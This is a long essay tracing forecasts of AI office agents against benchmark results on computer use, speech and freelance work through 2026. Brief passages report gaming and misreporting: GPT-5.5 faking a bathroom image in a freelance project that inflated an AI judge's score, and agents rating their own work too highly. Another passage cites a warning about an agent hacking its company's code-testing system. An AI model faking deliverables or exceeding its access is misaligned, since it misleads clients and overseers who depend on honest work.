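A model that could operate a computer came about half a year later than in the scenario. *Another Great Year for AI, 2024 -> 2025* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) dates Anthropic's computer use feature to October 2024. It also lists OpenAI's voice mode, which allowed realistic spoken conversations. By the end of 2024, people could talk to one company's model and have another company's model operate a computer, but they didn't yet have an agent that did both well.

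The general assistant predicted for stage 2 did not appear on time. In January 2025 the October list's author wrote that agents were not yet useful "outside of some narrow coding agents". Commenting on the debate around then, Kokotajlo said that in 2024 scores on important agent tests had risen faster than he expected, while big new models had come out more slowly.

Stage 4 was roughly right about programmers. By December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was writing nearly all of the October list author's code. Other office workers got a comparable product later. Fast Company Middle East (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Cowork, a version for people who aren't developers, in January 2026. It could work with files on the user's computer and had access to email and workplace programs such as Microsoft Teams. In the scenario, many millions of people were using such an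 agent as a coworker several months before that launch.

The scenario also relied on continual learning, which Gwern had expected too. Its agent trained on a huge number of customers' tasks, so within months it could reliably do more jobs. The October list included a similar prediction for 2024, which its author still marked as false in January 2026, although AI companies did use their models to help train the next ones.

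The date for stage 6 passed in September 2026 without superintelligence.

### Assistants for everyone

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on November 9, 2023, that software was "still pretty dumb" but would change completely within five years. People would stop switching between applications and instead tell their device in everyday language what they wanted to do. An agent could help write a business plan and create a presentation for it, and companies could make agents "part of every meeting so they can answer questions".

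Coverage overstated Gates's forecast. Taylor's *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant* (2023) claims in its headline that everyone will have an assistant within five years, but it quotes Gates as writing that anyone online "will be able to have" one, which is a prediction about availability rather than use. Both predictions run to November 2028. VentureBeat pointed out that Gates already had a stake in personal AI, so he wasn't a neutral observer. A few days before his post, OpenAI had released tools for developers to build assistants and described them as "baby steps" towards agents.

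Suleyman made a five-year forecast that would be easier to check. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 and three months to develop and sell a product. It would have to research the market, design the product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and collect the revenue. According to *2023 in AI predictions*, he thought an AI would quite likely do most of this by itself within five years, including negotiating with people by phone. That forecast runs until about the end of 2028. An AI could pass this test of capability even if few businesses let one run a product line.

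Eric Yuan, the founder and chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, wanted people to be able to send a "digital twin", an AI version of themselves, to meetings. In an interview, *The CEO of Zoom wants AI clones in meetings* (Patel, 2024), he said the twin could take part in decisions. It would probably start as a voice and later become a realistic three-dimensional figure. It would also go through its owner's email and pass on only the one or two messages it couldn't answer. According to *Zoom founder Eric Yuan wants ‘digital twins’ to attend meetings for you* (Royle, 2024), Yuan expected the twin to do 90% of a person's work and leave them with a three-day week.

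Yuan told Patel, "We're not there yet," but he thought it would happen "in a few years". The obstacles, he said, were that language models weren't good enough and that everyone was using the same ones, whereas a twin needed its own model based on its owner's data and circumstances. Owners could then adjust it, for instance by turning up its negotiating skills before a sales call.

Patel asked what would happen if somebody had a hundred twins and two of them gave different answers about the colour of their owner's next car. Yuan replied that the owner would control them all and could train each for a different purpose, such as sales or engineering. That doesn't explain how one twin would find out what another had just agreed to. Helping with a spreadsheet is an easier task for an agent, because the person on the call can see a wrong total and correct it immediately, whereas a twin's owner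 might learn of a bad decision only after colleagues had acted on it. A twin would therefore have to be far more reliable than an assistant whose user is present, and browser agents at the time still needed constant supervision.

In June 2024, the month the interview appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" around 2027. According to the blogger chrisspoke's summary in *#43*, a company would onboard this agent like a new employee. The agent would use the messaging program Slack and other ordinary software, and could work independently on large projects for weeks. If an agent could learn a job that way, companies would have much less integration work to do. Kokotajlo had similarly assumed in the debate that by the time AI could do a remote engineer's job, it could also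 do most of the work of integrating itself.

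## Why live video, speech and screen use took longer than expected

When Yuan and Aschenbrenner made their forecasts in June 2024, an agent that could join a video call seemed close. On May 13, OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that talked with its presenters in real time and helped one solve an equation he was writing in front of a phone camera. A day later, Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that answered spoken questions about whatever the camera was pointing at.

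To replace a colleague in a screen-sharing session, an agent has to follow changing images, converse without awkward pauses, click in the right place and remember what happened earlier in the session. By the end of 2024, companies had demonstrated some version of each ability. Combining them was harder because they share limited time and computing power. For instance, more detailed images take longer to process, which lengthens the pauses in conversation.

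### What companies showed and what people could use

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 could accept images, but for six months hardly anyone outside the company could use the feature. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to chat with a man about his drawings and hand gestures as he made them. Google had made the video by giving the model still images and typed prompts, then shortening its answers. Gemini could interpret the stills, but a person had already picked out the moments that mattered, which an agent on a live call has to do for itself.

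The demonstrations of May 2024 were live or filmed in real time. Even so, most people had to wait for the products.

| Feature | First shown | Wider release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input in GPT-4 | March 2023 | September 2023, paying ChatGPT users | 6 months |
| Spoken conversation with GPT-4o | May 2024 | September 2024, paying ChatGPT users | 4 months |
| Live video and screen sharing with GPT-4o | May 2024 | December 2024, paying ChatGPT users | 7 months |
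| Live camera conversation from Project Astra | May 2024 | May 2025, all users of the Gemini phone app | 12 months |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent, Operator | January 2025 | July 2025, as part of ChatGPT agent | 6 months |

OpenAI planned to start testing GPT-4o's voice mode with a small group of customers in late June 2024, but postponed the test by a month. It said it needed to make the model better at refusing some kinds of content and to prepare its systems to serve millions of people without slowing down. A demonstration couldn't have revealed the problem of serving that many people, because it needs only one fast connection.

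Computer use reached some customers sooner. Anthropic released its version to developers the same day it announced the feature, in October 2024, but warned that it was experimental and made mistakes. OpenAI's Operator was also available from its first day, but only to US subscribers who paid $200 a month.

These gaps lasted months, so they can't explain a delay of several years. The released products also did less than a colleague would. In December 2024, ChatGPT could discuss what was on a phone's screen but couldn't tap anything on it. Operator could click, but only in its own browser on OpenAI's computers, while the user typed instructions and watched.

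### Turning video into tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens. To add an image to the sequence, a second network called an encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers, which the model processes alongside the tokens for words. Video is a series of such images. If the software samples f frames a second, spends v tokens on each frame and a tokens on each second of sound, then

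tokens per hour = 3,600 × (f × v + a)

Google's *Media resolution* lists defaults of 70 tokens per video frame and 25 tokens per second of audio for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. Gemini samples one frame a second by default, so an hour of video with sound takes 342,000 tokens. For video with a lot of small text, such as a spreadsheet, Google recommends 280 tokens per frame, which raises the total to about 1.1 million. Google's video guide lists slightly different rates that give similar totals.

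A model's context window is the amount it can process at once. Gemini models commonly have a window of one million tokens, which holds almost three hours of ordinary video but slightly less than an hour of video showing a spreadsheet. GPT-4 launched with a standard window of about 8,000 tokens. Even at today's 70 tokens a frame, that window would have held less than two minutes of silent video.

Processing video also takes fewer tokens than it once did. Google used to encode every frame as 258 tokens, according to *How does Gemini process videos?*, so a million-token window held slightly less than an hour of video, regardless of what the video showed.

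Conversation adds to the cost, because the model needs the earlier part of the session each time it replies. Suppose an hour of video comes to H tokens and the model replies n times at regular intervals. If it processes the whole history again for each reply, the total is

H × (n + 1) / 2

With one reply a minute and H = 342,000, that is about 10.4 million tokens. At $10 per million input tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, the hour would cost about $104, more than most office workers earn in that time. Providers can greatly reduce this cost by storing the processed history and charging less to reuse it. Still, the calculation shows why an assistant that watches a whole meeting is much more expensive than one that answers a question about a single screenshot.

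### What happens between frames

Sampling once a second also loses information. Google warns that the default rate may miss details during rapid motion or quick scene changes. If something is visible for d seconds and the software samples f frames a second, the chance that at least one frame includes it is d × f, up to a maximum of 1. At one frame a second, an error message visible for 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame.

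This may not matter much for the spreadsheet with the wrong total, since the total stays on the screen until the next frame. The model is more likely to miss how the person got there, such as which menu they opened or which cells they dragged across. When someone says, "I keep doing this and it keeps breaking," those steps can be the whole problem.

Developers can raise the frame rate. Four frames a second would catch anything that lasts at least a quarter of a second, but an hour of video would then take about 4.1 million tokens at the setting for small text.

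For recorded video, Google offers an "agentic" mode in which the model first finds the relevant part and then requests frames from it, at a higher rate if necessary. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that it can find split-second changes that sampling once a second would miss. But the search takes time, and Google still recommends the ordinary mode for short clips when a fast answer matters. On a live call, the model also can't retrieve frames that the software never kept.

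Live sessions have tighter limits than recordings. Google gives a live Gemini session a context window of 128,000 tokens. Unless a developer turns on compression, a session with only sound ends after about 15 minutes, and a session with sound and video ends after about two minutes. Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions*, which covers the recent Gemini 3.8 Live, states the same limits. At the rates for recorded video, 128,000 tokens would last more than 20 minutes, so either live sessions use many more tokens per second or Google leaves a very wide margin.

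Google's *Session management with Live API* says that compression lets a session continue indefinitely. But compression drops or condenses earlier material to fit the session into the same window. If someone explains in the first minute of a call that the March figures are provisional, an agent that has lost this detail half an hour later could wrongly correct them. The window has at least grown from 32,000 tokens in an earlier version of the service, which Google Cloud's *Live API* describes.

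### Talking without awkward pauses

In 2009 the linguist Tanya Stivers and her colleagues compared conversations in ten languages and found that the average gap before an answer was about 0.2 seconds. That is too short to think of a reply, so people predict when the other person will finish and start preparing their answer before then.

Early voice assistants based on language models couldn't do this, because they were chains of three programs. The first transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third program read the reply aloud. The delay before the user heard anything was roughly

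delay = wait for silence + transcription + first words of the reply + start of the synthetic voice

Waiting for silence can by itself make an assistant too slow to reply. If it waits half a second to be sure the user has finished, it has already paused more than twice as long as a person would. If it waits less, it is more likely to interrupt someone who says, "The total should be..." and then looks for the figure.

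According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's old voice mode took 5.4 seconds on average to respond with GPT-4. GPT-4o, which processed and produced sound directly, took 0.32 seconds. This was the biggest single reduction in delay, and it made the May 2024 demonstration convincing.

A chain also loses information. The transcript rarely includes the speaker's tone or a second voice in the room, and mistakes carry over from one program to the next, as *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out. If the transcription program writes "column B" when the user said "column D", the language model has no recording to check. But a chain has advantages for office work, because a developer can put the strongest available language model in the middle and keep a readable record of what it received.

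Chains have become much faster. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes one that replies in 0.625 seconds on average and has a module that times replies based on what the user seems to intend. That delay is still about three times the usual gap between turns in human conversation, but few people would mind it when asking about a spreadsheet.

### Interruptions and overlapping speech

People say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking, pause mid-sentence, and interrupt when they notice a mistake, so conversation doesn't divide neatly into turns. A half-duplex system, like a walkie-talkie, can only listen or speak at any given moment, while a full-duplex system, like a telephone, does both at once.

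Researchers often test these abilities with Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of audio clips. As *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains, the original version measures whether a system stays quiet during the user's pauses, handles remarks like "mm-hm", replies when the user has finished and responds sensibly to interruptions. A later version adds background speech and a third person who talks to the user. These additions matter in an open-plan office, where an agent shouldn't act on an instruction meant for someone else.

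Models that process sound directly vary widely in how quickly they reply, and a quick reply can still be useless. *Context Spanning* (2026) compares four systems on the original test. Two replied about 0.07 seconds after the user finished, faster than people usually do, while the slowest took 1.3 seconds and replied in only 66% of the clips where it should have. Another answered interruptions after about a quarter of a second, but a language model acting as judge rated its answers 0.8 out of 5. In *D2* (2026), the full-duplex model BayLing-Duplex took 5.57 seconds to reply, as slow as the old ChatGPT chain.

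Deciding when to speak is the harder problem. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems on several types of conversation. The strongest detected 84.5% of the points where a speaker had finished, with a median delay of 0.37 seconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 0.99 seconds. These delays cover only detection, and a complete assistant would need more time to produce an answer.

A one-second delay in noticing an interruption is only a nuisance when an assistant is just talking. But if the agent also controls the mouse, it could send an email to the wrong client in that second, even as the user says "no, stop."

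*HiThink Turn* reports that its module reacted faster when it responded as soon as it recognised an interruption, instead of waiting until it recognised a request for an answer. On one set of clips, this small change raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 seconds to 1.3, although that is still slow when a user says "stop".

Comparisons between papers are rough. *TurnBench* notes that each benchmark defines interruptions and remarks like "mm-hm" differently, and the original Full-Duplex-Bench has only 55 clips for such remarks. Still, *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* found that most direct systems relied on extra components to decide when to speak, and that nobody had a stable, unified method.

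Speed also conflicts with intelligence. A small speech model can reply almost instantly but may be unable to fix a formula, while a large model can fix it but needs more time. *Context Spanning* connects a fast speech model to a separate language model that does the harder work. The combination was competitive at using tools, but it was weaker at handling interruptions and pauses and at conversations where one turn depended on another, as when a user says "No, the other column."

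Delays can also grow during a call. In *Gemini Live Native latency increases over session (real-time translation)*, a developer reports that Google's service responded in about 0.3 seconds at first, slowed to between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds after a few minutes, and recovered after a restart. The developer suspected that the accumulating context caused the slowdown. That is plausible, but this is one unconfirmed report about a translation product.

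### From a screenshot to a click

Computer use works in a loop. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's goal. The model returns an action, such as "click(300, 540)", which means a click 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The software carries out the click, takes another screenshot and repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

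Early multimodal models were often good at describing a screen but bad at clicking the right point on it. A screen of 1920 by 1080 has about two million pixels, and a spreadsheet cell 80 pixels wide and 20 high covers less than a thousandth of them. A model can learn from captioned pictures that an image contains a spreadsheet without learning exactly where cell D41 is.

Developers found two ways around this. One was to give the model the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen that programs provide for blind users' screen readers. It includes each element's coordinates, which the model can copy. The other was to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot and let the model choose a number. Neither works everywhere, because some programs have poor accessibility trees, and numbered boxes clutter a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells.

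Models have since become much better at pointing. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small elements in professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7%, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model. At that rate, about one click in fourteen would still miss, and these misses accumulate over a long task unless the agent notices them.

Accurate pointing also requires detailed images. For computer use, Google offers up to 2,240 tokens per screenshot, 32 times the default for a video frame and eight times the setting for video with small text. An agent that clicks therefore usually works from occasional detailed screenshots and a live video assistant from a steady series of coarser frames, whereas a human colleague on a call can do both jobs.

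### OSWorld

The best record of progress in computer use comes from OSWorld, a benchmark introduced in April 2024 (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWORLD*, 2024). It has 369 tasks in real programs, including a web browser, an email program and the office suite LibreOffice. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset, and starts from a prepared state, such as a half-finished spreadsheet. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, for example by reading the saved file, so any route to the right outcome counts. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this to pass them.

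The human baseline came from computer science students who had basic software skills but hadn't used these programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, typically in just under two minutes each. This is a modest standard, since an accountant who uses spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks.

GPT-4 did best, completing 12.24% of the tasks when it worked from the accessibility tree without images. With only screenshots, which is what a colleague on a call would see, the best score was 5.8%. On office tasks no setup scored above 9%, while the students managed about 72%. Xie and colleagues found that the models got coordinates wrong, repeated actions that hadn't worked and handled unexpected windows badly. These results came out a month before the GPT-4o demonstration and were a much better guide than the demonstration to how far away an office agent was.

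Scores then rose quickly. The maintainers fixed errors in the test and released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Most of the later figures below come from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results published by Yutori, an AI agent company. The Operator score is from *Checking in on AI-2027*, which reviews a well-known AI scenario published in April 2025.

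| Date | Model | Tasks completed | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model with screenshots alone | 5.8% | Original |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original |
| January 2025 | Operator | 38% | Original |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Verified |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified |
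| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified |

The table covers only single models. XLANG Lab's official site, *OSWorld*, separately lists "agentic frameworks" that combine several models, often one to plan and another to find where to click. One framework passed the students' score in December 2025, four months before any single model did, and the best framework had reached 90.2% by July 2026.

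The two versions of the test aren't identical. Operator's score fell from 38% to 31% on the revised test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 28% to 36%. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* also doubted that anyone had measured the human baseline again. The models' lead over the students is therefore uncertain by several points, but the increase in scores since 2024 is far too large to be due to the revision.

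Forecasts of these scores made in 2025 were fairly accurate. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 65% by August of that year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% on the revised test at the end of September, and a few days later a framework that made ten attempts at each task and picked the best reached 70%. Commenters disagreed about whether the forecast was off by one month or closer to two. That error is very small compared with those of the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, but the forecasters were looking only four months ahead.

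### Longer tasks and moving screens

An agent that completes 86% of two-minute tasks may still do poorly at longer office work. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWORLD 2.0*, a harder test with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, using an old-fashioned reimbursement site, finding the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and looking up missing personal details in an earlier claim. An email that changes the task may arrive while the agent is working.

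The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average of 54.8% of the available partial credit, at a cost of about $72 a task. The same model had scored about 83% on the older test. The agents could mostly click and write code, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user.

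Some of these failures concern memory. In the expense task, details that an agent had found early on were missing or wrong in the final claim. The agents kept track of the task mainly in their own condensed reasoning, which lost small facts over hundreds of steps. In another task, a chat message changed the rules for a purchase order while the agent was reading a different request, and the agent kept following the old rules.

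Other failures come from the delay between seeing the screen and acting on it. In one task, the agent has to book a hotel room on a page where a pop-up advertisement keeps moving. The agent correctly identifies the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. If the pop-up drifts at 50 pixels a second and the agent takes three seconds to act, the click will land 150 pixels away from the button. A more accurate model would make the same mistake unless it was also faster or could predict the movement.

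This matters for the video call because the user can also change the shared screen. While the agent is deciding where to click, the user may scroll down, sort a column or close the window. The agent's action is then based on an out-of-date view of the screen. Computer-use products often avoid this problem by giving the agent its own browser or computer, but then the user and the agent are no longer working on the same screen.

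Short tasks weren't reliably easy for agents either. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, often because they required quick reactions or a visual check. This counts against forecasts based only on time horizons, the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, because a step that takes a person one second, such as closing a pop-up, may still be hard for an agent. The evidence on live screens is still limited, since only six of the 108 tasks have a constantly changing display and only ten have new information arriving midway.

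Scores on this test are rising quickly too. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the partial credit on the subset that works without internet access, taking about 40 minutes a task. Scores for full completion are lower. The tracking site Steel lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as the best ordinary result, and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 in a run for which Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. The test's maintainers also changed tasks in August, so part of the rise since June may come from that revision.

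OpenAI has also tried to fix some of the failures that make agents hard to work with. It says earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and dropped the original request, whereas GPT-6 Astra makes the correction and continues with the rest of the task. In the company's Codex app, the model can ask a question and keep working on the parts that don't depend on the answer. It can also keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. These abilities would be useful in a colleague, but the company's examples involve delegated work in which a wait of several minutes is acceptable.

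### Which parts were slow

Video generation advanced much faster than live video understanding. OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. Sora 2, which also produces sound, came out on September 30, 2025, and its app ranked third on Apple's App Store within 48 hours, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*. Gwern was close to right when he judged in 2022 that video generation needed only engineering and scale.

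Video generation is easier to turn into a product than a live assistant because the user can wait a few minutes and throw away bad results. The video also doesn't have to be accurate. A clip of an office with an impossible staircase in the background may still be good enough for an advertisement. An assistant on a call has about a second to respond, gets one attempt, and has to read the number in a spreadsheet cell correctly.

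Synthetic speech benefits from the same tolerance, and Gwern was only a little early in calling it "pretty much solved" in 2022. By 2024, GPT-4o's voice was lifelike. The systems that control when the voice speaks are still far from perfect, as the results from *TurnBench* show. People who heard the demonstration could easily mistake a natural voice for natural conversation, because the two sound the same when those systems work well.

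Most of the parts improved quickly. Scores for computer use with screenshots alone rose from 5.8% to 86% in 28 months on the same kind of task, and the typical delay before a spoken reply fell from several seconds to less than one. It took longer than expected to build an agent that could do all of this at once, reliably enough to be left in control of somebody's screen.

Nobody can say precisely how late agents were in combining live video, speech and screen use, because the main tests measure these abilities separately. Full-Duplex-Bench plays speech to a system that has no screen to operate. OSWorld 2.0 has a simulated user who answers the agent's questions but doesn't talk over the agent or grab the mouse. Even with both sets of scores, a forecaster can't tell how much worse an agent gets when it has to listen, watch and click at the same time.

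## 2025: the year agents were to join the workforce

By January 2025, AI companies were selling the main parts of an office agent separately, and their executives began forecasting that agents would start work that year.

### Three forecasts and their hedges

The best-known forecast came from *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), in which OpenAI's chief executive wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that these might "materially change the output of companies". He also hedged with "we believe", although one sentence earlier he was "confident" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), which dates the post to January 6, dropped the hedges and reported that agents "will" join the workforce.

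Altman's forecast can't be scored because "may" doesn't give a probability. Without the predicted change, his Brier score would be 0.09 if he meant a 30% chance and 0.64 if he meant 80%. He also didn't specify how many companies had to change, or by how much.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21 that he thought 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, as Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reported. Weil said there was "no question" that agents would be able to do such chores, but he was less sure when. Axios' newsletter *AI+* (2025) gave his date as "likely as soon as this year". By March 11 he no longer hedged the date, telling a conference, "This is the year", according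 to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025).

OpenAI released Operator two days after Weil's remarks in Davos. He presumably knew the launch date, so he was partly announcing a product.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, described agents much closer to employees. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025), published on April 22, reported that the company expected virtual employees to begin operating on corporate networks within a year, with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords, and far more autonomy than the agents of the time. The deadline is in Axios's words, which may have left out a hedge of Clinton's. He meant the forecast as a security warning, and wondered who would be responsible if an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks hacked the system its company used to test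 new code. It was also unclear whether offices were ready for virtual employees. In 2024 Lattice, which sells performance-management software, proposed putting AI bots on organisation charts but quickly backed down after complaints.

| Forecaster | Deadline | Success on a lenient reading | Success on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | End of 2025 | Agents noticeably change what a few companies produce | Agents do so in many industries |
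| Weil | End of 2025 | ChatGPT can fill out a form or book a table | People routinely leave such chores to it |
| Clinton | April 2026 | Some companies give agents their own accounts and roles | Most large companies do |

### Twelve months and 99 percent

Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, expected a longer wait. In December 2024, he thought agents were at least a year away from being autonomous, according to Axios' *AI+ SF Summit* (2024). His estimate is compatible with Clinton's deadline, but only barely with Altman's.

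Logan Kilpatrick ran Google AI Studio, a service that gives developers access to Google's models. In early 2025 he thought AI vision was ready for wide use but agents "still need a little more work" before a billion people could use them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in 2025 will be all about managing inflated expectations* (2025). He observed that people usually adopt a capability widely about twelve months after it becomes technically possible, which pointed to 2026 for agents.

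Unlike many forecasts of the time, Kilpatrick's rule separates capability from deployment, but it is unclear when the twelve months begin. Wide adoption should have come in October 2025 if they began with Anthropic's first computer-use feature, but should come in February or March 2027 if they began when a single model first beat the students on OSWorld, the test of short computer tasks.

Mustafa Suleyman had predicted that AI would start acting on people's behalf in 2025, but he didn't expect it to do so dependably. In June 2024 he said that models might handle some narrow tasks on their own within two years but would need two more generations to work consistently. Models chose exactly the right function for a request about 80% of the time, and he thought people would need 99% before they trusted an agent. He estimated that reaching 99% would take about 100 times more computing power, which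 he didn't expect before GPT-6.

An agent that is right 80% of the time makes twenty times as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time. If a task requires ten correct choices and the agent can't correct its mistakes, it succeeds 11% of the time at 80% accuracy and 90% of the time at 99% accuracy. If the task requires fifty correct choices, even an agent with 99% accuracy succeeds only 61% of the time. Suleyman's threshold is therefore reasonable for short errands but too low for a long project, unless the agent can correct its own mistakes.

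Another problem, according to The Decoder, was that people disagreed about what an agent was. Anthropic distinguished agents, which decide their own next step, from workflows, in which a language model carries out steps that a programmer has set in advance. Many companies were selling workflows, or chatbots with access to a database, as agents. A business that bought one of these in 2025 could sincerely report that it was using an agent.

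### The first general agents and the coding agents

Operator became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport (2026) describes ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes on a property website, trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

This is a single example chosen by a critic, but rival products were no better on average. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) compared four general agents on everyday tasks in December 2025. Manus scored 0.645 out of 1, Genspark 0.635, ChatGPT agent 0.626 and MiniMax's agent 0.562. The paper concluded that agents built on other companies' models did about as well as agents that their developers had specially trained. This suggests that by the end of the year no company had found a way to make a general agent dependable.

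Programmers had a very different year. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agent in May. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by November. A developer commenting on Newport's post wrote that almost all of their work had changed from a few years earlier. The same developer warned that an agent is a model reasoning in a loop, and that somebody has to develop and debug that loop, which doesn't always do something useful.

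### A simulated software company

Before 2025 began, researchers had measured the gap between agents' performance in programming and in other office work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) simulates a software company with a code repository, online office suite, planning software and chat program. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, whom the agent can message for information missing from its instructions. Twenty students, programmers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours creating 175 tasks in software development, project management, human resources, finance and other areas.

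Each task has several checkpoints that are worth points. S is 1 if the agent reaches all of them and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent's score for the task is

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S

An agent that earns three quarters of the points therefore scores only 37.5%. This rule makes sense for office work, because someone still has to finish a nearly complete expense claim.

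Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first round of tests, completing 24% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues later added newer models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3%, with an average score of 39.3%. Those percentages imply that it earned only about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed, so a typical failure fell well short of completion. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 27 steps and cost just over $4 per task.

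The agents did better at software development than at administration, finance and data science, where many models completed no tasks. The office tasks would arguably be easier for a person. Some involve collecting information from several colleagues and entering it in a spreadsheet. Xu and colleagues suspected that AI companies had concentrated on coding because it had prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, whereas companies keep their administrative and financial records private.

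Agents made some mistakes that a person would rarely make. One couldn't close a welcome message blocking the office suite. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and finished the task without contacting that person. A third couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name. An office could probably tolerate the first two failures, but the third would leave false information in a company's records.

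The test has no human baseline, and its tasks are simpler than much office work because a program must be able to check most results. Xu and colleagues warned against using it to predict whether agents could take over whole jobs. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a paper by other researchers, adapted the test's environment to give agents a large set of ready-made tools, which could save them some clicking.

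### Paid freelance work

Freelance projects come closer to the work that businesses pay for. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 of them, including product designs, animated videos, floor plans and data analysis. Most were past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost about $144,000.

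Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent passes a project if its work fulfils the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes, with no partial credit.

The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. ChatGPT agent automated three. Chance could easily produce a gap of three projects, so the ranking means little. But even with a generous margin of error, Manus's true rate is no more than about 5%.

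In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, about 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes childlike, and about 36% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too early. Some projects failed for more than one reason. Most of the successes involved sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports or looking up data. Scale Labs states that graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time.

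Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 1.25% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The July figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026). Some early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported 16.1% in *AI打工大排行* (2026) and explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

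Better models account for only part of the increase. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had $50 and Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, had $150. All three had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the results, because agents tend to rate their own work too highly. It didn't publish separate figures for the effects of the new set-up and the new models.

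The Center also tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times its real score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and agents were still bad at this. Forecasters who rely on AI-graded tests of office work could therefore expect too much of agents too soon.

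Projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. The models failed at transcribing music, which is fairly quick for a professional, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. The time a person needs was also a poor guide to what an agent could do on the longer computer-use tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

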